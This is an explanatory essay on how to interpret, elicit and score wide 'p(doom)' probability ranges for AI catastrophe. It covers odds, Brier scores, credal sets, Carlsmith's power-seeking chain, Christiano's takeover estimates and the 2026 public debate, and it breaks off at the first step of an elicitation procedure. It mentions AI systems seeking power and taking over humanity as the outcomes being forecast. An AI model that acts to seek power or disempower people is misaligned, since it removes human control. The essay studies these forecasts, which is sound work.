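# Wide probability ranges in AI risk forecasts, and how to elicit, combine and score them

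## What "10 to 90 percent" can mean

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some similarly bad outcome. Researchers, executives and journalists share these figures in interviews and surveys. Many answers are ranges, such as 10 to 90 percent, or bounds, such as "more than 10 percent", rather than single numbers. Anyone who wants to combine or score such answers must first work out what the speakers meant.

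A much-repeated example comes from a 2023 podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in which Rob Wiblin interviewed Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Wiblin asked for his p(doom), and Leike did not want to give one. He thought his answer would depend more on his mood than on any property of the world, and that working out an accurate figure would mean adding up over a huge space of scenarios for little benefit. Wiblin then offered a guess of "more than 10% and less than 90%". Wiblin said this was high enough to make lowering the risk incredibly important and low enough to leave hope, and that where the figure fell within the range would make little difference to his day-to-day decisions. Leike replied that he would probably give that range too. The range now circulates as Leike's, although Wiblin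 suggested it first. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to a book on extinction risk from AI, reproduces both halves of the exchange.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term "p(doom)" in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that some of them wanted attention. The term became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as a subjective probability and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. "Doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, according to the paper, depending on the speaker.

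### Probability, odds and scores

"Subjective" here means that the number measures a degree of belief. It can't be a frequency, since there is no stock of past civilisations that built advanced AI and either survived or didn't. On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out, a person's belief in an event is a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers for two events that cannot both happen add up. Bets give the number a practical meaning. If a ticket pays $1 should the event happen, a person whose probability is 20 percent values the ticket at 20 cents. (Nobody would collect on an extinction ticket, which is a nuisance for actual betting but does no harm to the definition.)

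A probability can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Ten percent is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or odds of 1:9. Odds are useful because a person can update them on new evidence by multiplying. If a piece of news is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, a person who hears it should triple their odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before.

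A forecast can't be graded until its resolution, when it becomes clear whether the event happened. After many resolutions, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 percent chance, about ten of them occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be assessed from a single one.

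A single forecast can still get a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who says 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. One who says 10 percent scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

| Stated probability | Odds | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
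|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome rewards honest reporting. If a forecaster believes *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so honesty gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) point out in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that the classical proper rules assume the forecaster has one precise probability to report, which a person who answers "10 to 90 percent" has not supplied.

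### A range is not an interval

A probability range of "10 to 90 percent" is different from the error bar that people put around a date or a cost. An old survey of AI researchers, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, provides an example of the latter. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that human-level machine intelligence would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. If we treat the outer two as one person's opinion, they form an interval for an unknown date, with a 10 percent chance that it comes before 2022, an 80 percent chance that it falls between 2022 and 2075, and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2075 or never.

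If the machines arrive in 2100, that interval will have missed the date. One miss is weak evidence against the forecaster, because well-calibrated 80 percent intervals miss one time in five. Over many intervals, anybody can check the forecaster's calibration by counting the share that contained the true value.

When a range of 10 to 90 percent is for a single catastrophe, no outcome can show that the range was wrong, barring confusion about whether the catastrophe happened. The outcome is either 1 or 0. Neither number lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but the outcome isn't a probability, so it can't fall inside or outside the range. Brier scores can't show that the range was wrong either. If the catastrophe happens, the probabilities in the range score from 0.01 (at 90 percent) to 0.81 (at 10 percent). If it doesn't, they score from 0.01 (at 10 percent) to 0.81 (at 90 percent).

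A range can be read as error bars around a "true" probability if repeated trials could measure that probability. For example, if all anyone knows is that a coin's bias lies between 2/3 and 1 in favour of heads, a thousand tosses will locate it. Nobody can repeat the arrival of advanced AI, so this reading doesn't work for forecasts about it.

### Four things the speaker may mean

On the most literal reading, the speaker's belief is a credal set, a set of probabilities, and no single number represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The person's belief is the opinion of the whole committee, and the range runs from the lowest member's probability to the highest. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain lies between 60 and 80 percent, Singh and colleagues write, the truthful report is the whole range. The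 philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1985 that people can refuse to give a single number without being confused about what they believe. In a passage that appears in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he described a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence would make any definite number arbitrary.

This might sound like a distinction without a difference, but it can show up in what people choose. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn. It holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in some unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue. The second requires blue to be more probable than red, since yellow appears on both sides and cancels. No single set of probabilities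 fits both choices. A credal set does, with red at 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3, if the bettor also prefers known chances to unknown ones. (There is a rival explanation, that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet on a mystery urn of knowing something about it.)

*Imprecise Probability I*, a post on LessWrong, offers a simpler test, at least in theory. It treats the two ends of a range as a buying price and a selling price. A person at 10 to 90 percent would pay up to 10 cents for the $1 ticket on catastrophe and would sell one for 90 cents or more. At 50 cents they have no preference, and they still have none at 49 cents, whereas a person whose probability was exactly 50 percent would buy at 49.

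Other speakers have a best guess and are reporting how far it might move if they thought harder. Wiblin's remark fits this reading, since he introduced his range by saying that he had not spent much time pinning the number down. So does Leike's complaint about his mood. Levi distinguished this case from his own because here a number exists, or would exist after some reflection, but the speaker has poor access to it. The mathematics also differs. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Two people who both say "somewhere between 10 and 90" might therefore have different probabilities now. Someone who gives even chances to ending up at 10 percent or at 90 percent is at 50 percent, while someone who thinks 10 is three times as likely as 90 is at 30 percent (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9).

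A range can also combine precise answers to different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Condensing these to "20 to 46 percent" would make two precise estimates look like one vague one. Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the things the term can refer to, including death from AI within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after human-level AI arrives, if it arrives, or shortly after superintelligence, and "like 10 other things". Estimates also depend on whether forecasters take other people's opinions into account. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, gave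 more than 50 percent as his personal estimate, but 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him.

The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its definitions. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to any single p(doom) because the figure depends on how society responds. Two people may give the same high number, one because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it could but won't. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the risk at 90 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they act together, and gives joint action a one in four chance. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If they reported "10 to 90 percent", they would be giving the risks in the two cases rather than their overall estimate. Leike's remark about the many scenarios he would have to add up suggests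 a range of this kind.

Finally, the ends may be a floor and a ceiling that the speaker chose to support an argument. Wiblin also did this when he argued that the risk was too high to ignore and too low for despair. Fewer listeners will dispute a safe bound than a best guess, so the bound may be far from what the speaker believes. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the probability of transformative AI arriving within twenty years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness" and at least 1 percent with high robustness. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that this gave readers only the lower bound, and called it an example of a habit of low-balling in public.

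Sometimes the bounds describe which estimates the speaker would accept from other people, not the speaker's own probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2023 that he thought doom was 70 percent likely and that people who put it below about 20 percent were being very unreasonable. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover, in the scenario he was discussing, under 10 percent or over 90. Lists of p(doom) figures now include "10–90%" as if it were his own estimate.

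Surveys that ask about thresholds have a related weakness. In a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading machine-learning conferences, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. That figure doesn't show whether they gave it 10 percent or 95 percent.

More than one of these readings can apply to the same speaker, as was plainly the case in the 2023 interview. One man had not bothered to work out a definite number, and the other doubted that working it out would help. Neither argued for anything much like Levi's position that the evidence forbids a definite number. It would be a mistake to treat "10 to 90 percent" as a considered credal set merely because it has the same form.

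### How much the range rules out

A range this wide is still informative, which is easier to see in odds than in percentages. Ten percent is odds of 1:9 and 90 percent is 9:1, a difference of a factor of 81. To move from 10 to 90 percent, a person would need evidence that is 81 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

A range of 0.1 to 1 percent sounds far more exact than one of 10 to 90 percent because it spans 0.9 percentage points instead of 80. Its odds still run from 1:999 to 1:99, a factor of about 10. On a logarithmic scale of odds, where equal steps stand for equal amounts of evidence, the 10-to-90 range is only about 1.9 times as wide. Percentage points make differences near zero look small, so two people whose estimates there differ tenfold can seem to nearly agree.

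The range also rules out many opinions that people actually hold. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01 percent, or odds of less than 1:9,999. The odds at the bottom of Wiblin's range are at least 1,111 times higher, a much bigger gap than the one between the two ends of the range. Someone who says "10 to 90 percent" therefore firmly disagrees with LeCun, and also with anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain. A listener who takes the range to mean "no idea" misses this.

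Whether a range of 10 to 90 percent is precise enough depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 2 percent, it is worth taking at every probability in the range, and narrowing the range would change nothing. If another measure is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 50 percent, the range doesn't settle whether to take it. Knowing only that the risk is "more than 10 percent" would justify the first precaution just as well. An upper limit matters only for measures that stop making sense when the risk is very high.

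## Why forecasters give such wide ranges

Forecasters give wide ranges partly because they have little to calculate with on this subject. Other reasons are what they want to achieve with their answer and how people use numbers in conversation. Different reasons produce different ranges. For instance, a forecaster who multiplies uncertain steps together tends to get a low range, while one who has no idea tends to give a range centred on 50%.

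### No precedent and no accepted theory

An insurer can put a figure on a driver's risk because it has records of many similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction from AI has no reference class. People have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

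A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Researchers can estimate the risk from an asteroid far larger than any they have seen strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance, the unknowns in AI risk. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

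In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records) spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The odds at the top of that range are 54 times the odds at the bottom, which makes it nearly as wide as a range from 10 to 90 percent, where the factor is 81. The experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. If one group had held strong evidence that the other lacked, months of argument should have narrowed the gap.

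In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky thought it perhaps unsurprising that estimates of AI risk run from about 1 to about 99 percent, given how little anyone knows about when powerful AI will arrive and how. These estimates come from different people, but a forecaster who sees informed colleagues disagree this much has a reason to widen their own range.

The lack of precedent can't be the whole explanation for a range of 10 to 90 percent, because anyone who gives that range is claiming to know something. Total ignorance would justify an even wider range, like the one Geoffrey Hinton gave in March 2023. When a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between naught and 100 percent, according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

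Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with policy than with ranges. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict what people do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, because of a probability that the forecaster can't justify to a sceptic. In their view, a good record on other questions doesn't make up for the missing justification. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Their answers differ only when the true probability is below 1 percent, and then by less than one percentage point, so it would take something like a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to tell them apart reliably. This is a good reason not to trust anyone's record to separate 1 percent from one in a million. It doesn't apply to the difference between 10 and 90 percent,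 which a handful of resolved questions would reveal if anyone could find questions similar enough to those about AI risk.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But they largely accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and object to using these particular ones in policy. A stronger objection, from a reader's comment on their essay, is that they also call restricting AI development "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. A footnote to the essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are already imposing a risk on everyone else would place the burden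 on the companies, and facts about forecasting can't settle which of them is right.

### Uncertainty along a chain of steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, and a forecaster puts the probability of each, given the ones before it, between 60 and 90 percent. Multiplying the five low figures gives 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, and multiplying the five high ones gives 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The forecaster's range for the catastrophe therefore covers about half the scale, even though each of the five judgements was fairly confident.

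Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known chain of this kind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) breaks the risk by 2070 into six steps. His original figures were as follows.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
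| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called these figures unstable and gave low and high estimates of 0.1 and 40 percent for the whole chain. By 2022 he had raised his overall probability to more than 10 percent.

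Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 percent, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77 percent. Multiplying six steps together magnified their disagreement, but they also disagreed greatly about the steps themselves, since Thorstad's figure requires an average of about 8 percent per step and Soares's requires about 96 percent.

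The range of 8 to 59 percent is also too wide for a forecaster whose doubts about the five steps are unrelated, because high figures at some steps tend to offset low figures at others. The product reaches 8 percent only if every step is at the bottom of its range. Suppose each step's figure is equally likely to fall anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all five fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges is one in 100,000, and nine times out of ten the product lies between about 15 and 35 percent.

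Errors in the five estimates stop offsetting each other if one doubt affects them all. Someone unsure whether AI developers are competent might move all five figures up or down together, and a range of 8 to 59 percent would then be about right. Most forecasters probably fall between this case and the one where the errors are independent.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps tends to give a low answer, so it doesn't explain a range as high as Leike's 10 to 90 percent well. To get that range from five steps, a forecaster would need to put each step between 63 and 98 percent, and 98 percent is very high confidence to have in all five. When the uncertainty at each step spans orders of magnitude, the results cluster near zero. Bates used a model of this kind in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, reached a best estimate of 1.6 percent and thought the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

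Carlsmith listed several ways in which the method might mislead. People may fail to imagine how much the truth of the earlier steps should raise their confidence in the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case adding steps pushes the answer down regardless of the facts. And a catastrophe could happen without all six steps being true, so the product is really a lower bound. (He added that using very few steps has its own danger, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong.)

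Some reviewers thought the chain should instead treat survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. If survival has five such requirements and a forecaster gives each a probability of 60 to 90 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 41 to 92 percent. The same cautious figures can therefore produce a low or a high range of risk, depending on which outcome the forecaster breaks down into steps.

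### A lower bound is enough for the argument

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the forum comment about low-balling, mentioned earlier, in reply to Carlsmith's draft. He understood why people publish only the bottom of their range, because it is easier to defend and is enough to justify the action they want. But he worried that readers would anchor on it. He also thought low numbers sound more modest than they are, since anyone who puts the risk by 2070 at 5 percent is 95 percent sure that the catastrophe won't happen by then. Carlsmith replied that it is more cautious to plan around higher estimates, but that a best guess is different, and inflating it to be safe would also mislead people.

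In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the year's most widely discussed lower bound. He wrote on X about the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Press coverage soon dropped the "more than" from Hubinger's figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly, but then called his figure a one in ten chance and moved the deadline to 2030. The title of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also omits "more than". A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. The 2030 date may come from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), credited Hubinger's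 figure to Coxon.

If speakers pick a bound because it is easy to defend, their private estimates should be higher than their public ones. Coxon, a former insider, made a similar claim when he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. One person's recollection is weak evidence, but anyone could test the claim by surveying the same people anonymously.

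### Vague answers are safer

Widening an estimate makes it more likely to be right but less likely to be useful. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied this trade-off in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In one of their examples, people compared two estimates of what the US federal government spent on education in 1987, $20 to $40 billion and $18 to $20 billion. Most people preferred the narrower estimate, although the true figure was $22.5 billion, which only the wider one contained.

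Yaniv and Foster proposed that listeners judge an interval by a penalty with two parts:

|*t* − *m*| / *g* + *α* ln *g*

Here *t* is the true value, *m* the midpoint of the interval, *g* its width, and *α* the weight the listener puts on informativeness. Widening the interval around a given midpoint shrinks the error term and increases the width term. In the education example, the narrow estimate has the lower penalty when *α* is above about 0.6.

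Forecasters of a single catastrophe don't face quite the same choice, since no outcome can show that their range was wrong, however narrow it is. Widening it does protect them from blame. Someone who says 80 percent looks wrong if the event doesn't happen, and someone who says 20 percent looks wrong if it does. A range that straddles 50 never looks wrong in this way. (For dates and costs, where the outcome can expose a miss, people usually make their intervals too narrow.)

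Shendruk's table of public figures lists the p(doom) of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as ">0%", a safe answer that hardly anyone would contradict. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, might disagree, since he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

Listeners mostly want more precision than speakers like to give. In 1990 Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found that most speakers preferred to express probabilities in words, while most listeners preferred to get numbers. But listeners don't seem to think less of a speaker for expressing uncertainty in numbers. In eleven studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons gave people advice about uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not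 sure", but not of those who gave an interval of possible outcomes or a numerical probability. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported that putting a numerical interval around a statistic, such as an unemployment figure, reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

Those intervals were for quantities that a listener could still picture. Listeners may react worse to a range as wide as 10 to 90 percent for the probability of a single event. If fear of blame makes the range so wide, the speaker should be able to narrow it for a client who needs to make a decision and has promised not to quote them.

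### Round numbers, and 50 for "I don't know"

Nearly all published p(doom) figures are round numbers. Shendruk's table lists 10 to 25 percent for Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, 10 to 30 percent for Elon Musk, and lower bounds of 80 and 95 percent for two prominent campaigners on AI risk. These are all multiples of five, as are the probabilities Carlsmith gives for his six steps.

Rounding a probability loses more information near 0 or 100 percent than near 50 percent. If "10 percent" can mean anything from 5 to 15 percent, the odds range from 1:19 to about 1:6, a factor of more than three. If "50 percent" can mean anything from 45 to 55 percent, the odds vary by a factor of only 1.5. It is therefore often more useful to ask a forecaster about the lower figure of a range.

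An answer of 50% may not be a probability estimate. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often say 50 when they mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Surveys that ask for probabilities tend to get far more 50s than 40s or 60s. The excess was larger when the question was open-ended than when people saw a scale from 0 to 100, which suggests that seeing the scale led some of them to treat the answer as a quantity.

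When someone gives a probability of 50 percent, it can be hard to tell whether they mean it as an estimate or as a way of saying they have no idea. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, seems to have meant both when he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) explains that he was "not claiming precision" and was pointing out that several of the most basic debates about AI remain unresolved. But he also argues for the figure from AI's likely abilities and motives and from how people might respond, and uses it to support pausing AI development now.

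A range of 10 to 90 percent is centred on 50, so it could also just mean "I don't know". One way to check is to ask the forecaster about two deadlines. Someone with a real estimate should give a lower range for a catastrophe by 2030 than for one by 2100, because any catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2100. Someone without one may well give 10 to 90 percent both times.

### The public argument of autumn 2026

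Hubinger's post took p(doom) from specialist forums into general newspapers and blogs, and much of the response was hostile. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She wrote that there is no agreed way to calculate it, that there would be no data to put into the calculation if there were, and that averaging many experts' guesses only produces another guess. The engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to who had given the number, because when a lead scientist at Anthropic gives a probability, most people assume that it is based on expertise and evidence. Gold wanted researchers to warn the public by explaining what could go wrong, without giving a number.

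The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by pinning down their forecasts, setting a deadline and waiting. That approach doesn't help much with a forecast of human extinction. Harford also doubted that a good number would help. He described planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles.

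Geoffrey Hinton agreed with the critics that such numbers are guesses. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he told CNN in August that anyone who gives them is making "a wild guess", although his own guess was 10 to 20 percent. In September he told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In the same interview, by 凤凰网科技's account, he said that a figure of only 1 percent would be silly. These statements are consistent if he thinks he can rule out some values but can't choose among the rest, and a range is a reasonable way to report that.

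Huang called Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he had been pointing to a serious risk and hadn't predicted anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison works just as well at 5 or 40 percent, so a lower bound was enough for his purpose.

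The mathematician Timothy Gowers came closer to doing without a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, yet he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high. He still calculated that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. Someone can attempt this calculation without knowing whether the total risk is 10 percent or 90, but they need an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk, and evidence for that is no easier to find.

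The best argument for giving a rough number is that words are vaguer than people realise. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent, a range nearly as wide as Leike's, and they hadn't noticed that they disagreed. For *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories, like those that intelligence analysts use words for. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Those forecasts were on questions with plenty of precedents, so the result doesn't show that anyone's p(doom) deserves to be precise, but it does show that experienced forecasters can hold real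 information that is lost when they use a word like "might".

Numbers can mislead listeners too, but they can also reveal disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. This bewildered experts, but only because she had given a figure. If she had said that AI "might" cause a catastrophe and that she was optimistic on the whole, they would probably have agreed without finding out how far apart they were.

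## Asking for a range so that it can be used

Comparing two people's figures is useful only if they answered the same question. An interviewer should therefore fix the event, the date and the conditions before asking for any number. The interviewer should then find out what the forecaster means by a range before recording a lower figure, an upper figure and a best guess.

### Fix the event, the date and the conditions

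People often asked Paul Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and in a 2023 post he answered several versions of the question. The 20 and 46 percent mentioned earlier are two of his answers.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover comes later | 7% |
| An AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
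| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war, as AI arrives or soon after | 9% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46 percent is the sum of 22, 9 and 15. Someone quoting Christiano's p(doom) could correctly give 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on which outcome they meant. The odds at 46 percent are about seven times the odds at 11 percent, and none of that difference comes from uncertainty about AI.

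Even with this list, one reader had to ask what "dying" covered, and Christiano explained that by "most humans" he meant more than half. Another asked whether the 11 percent had the same ten-year limit as the 20 percent. The ten years start when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so nobody can say yet when the forecast will resolve.

The conditions in a question need the same care. Christiano's figures allow for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. With no effort to avoid a takeover, he put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50 percent instead of 15. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought it might be 80 to 90 percent. But he wasn't sure what "no effort" meant, because it is hard to separate government regulation from what companies do voluntarily to make a good product. He called this "a pretty serious ambiguity", and an interviewer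 who uses such a condition should expect forecasters to interpret it differently.

### Find out what the range means

A range can be a credal set, a best guess that might change, a mixture of answers to different questions, or a pair of bounds that the speaker chose for an argument. You can test for each with a different follow-up question.

For a credal set, the interviewer can ask about prices: "What is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and what is the least you would accept to sell one?" These prices, as mentioned earlier, are the two ends of the range, also called the lower and upper probability. People who find it strange to sell a ticket can answer two questions about buying instead. Selling a ticket on the catastrophe for 90 cents leaves a person 10 cents worse off if it happens and 90 cents better off if it doesn't. Paying 10 cents for a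 ticket that pays $1 if there is *no* catastrophe has exactly the same results. In general,

upper probability of an event = 1 − lower probability that it does not happen

A person whose range is 10 to 90 percent will therefore pay at most 10 cents for either ticket. The two prices add up to 20 cents, which is 80 cents less than the dollar, and that difference matches the width of the range. Someone with a single probability will pay prices that add up to exactly $1. If the prices add up to more than $1, the forecaster has made a mistake, because anyone who buys both tickets at those prices is sure to lose money.

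A gap between the two prices doesn't prove that the forecaster has a credal set. The forecaster may want a profit, as dealers do, or may dislike risk or distrust whoever offers the bet. Comparing two bets with the same prize removes some of these motives. The Uncertainty Project's *Estimator Calibration* describes such a test for 90 percent intervals. The estimator chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value lies inside the interval and winning $1,000 on a wheel with nine winning slices out of ten. An estimator who prefers the interval has made it too wide, and one who prefers the wheel has made it too narrow.

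For a single event, the interviewer can offer the forecaster a choice between a prize if the catastrophe happens and the same prize if a wheel spin wins, then vary the wheel's chance of winning. A forecaster whose probability is 50 percent will switch to the wheel once its chance passes 50 percent. One with a credal set of 10 to 90 percent will prefer the event when the wheel's chance is below 10 percent, prefer the wheel when it is above 90 percent, and have no settled preference in between. It helps to choose a catastrophe that would leave survivors, because otherwise nobody could collect the prize.

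A forecaster whose best guess might move should instead be asked where it might be in a year. Christiano wrote that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. One reader suggested that he report the average and the spread of these answers. Another asked how far his numbers would move if he were a superforecaster who had reviewed all the public information and thought hard about it. That question separates what the forecaster hasn't yet worked out from what nobody knows. Asking about next year mixes the two, because by then the forecaster will have had time to think and the world will have changed.

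The interviewer can check the answer to either version for coherence, because a forecaster's probability today should be the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If a forecaster at 50 percent expects to be at either 10 or 90 percent in a year, they expect evidence strong enough to multiply or divide their odds by nine. The interviewer can ask what that evidence might be. A forecaster who can't think of any probably didn't mean the range as a forecast of how their probability will change.

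If the range combines several scenarios, the interviewer should ask how likely each scenario is and how likely the outcome is under each one. If the person chose the ends to support an argument, a good question is "What single number would you use for a decision of your own if nobody could quote you?" A person who says "more than 10 percent" in public might answer 12 or 60. If the bounds describe the opinions the person would accept from others, the interviewer can ask whether they merely disagree with someone who says 5 percent or think that person is being unreasonable.

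### The four-step question

Once the meaning is clear, the way an interviewer asks for the figures affects how good they are. Most of the evidence on this comes from intervals for quantities. Researchers have traditionally asked experts for a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, having told them how confident to be, for example 80 percent. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let the experts state the confidence themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

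1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
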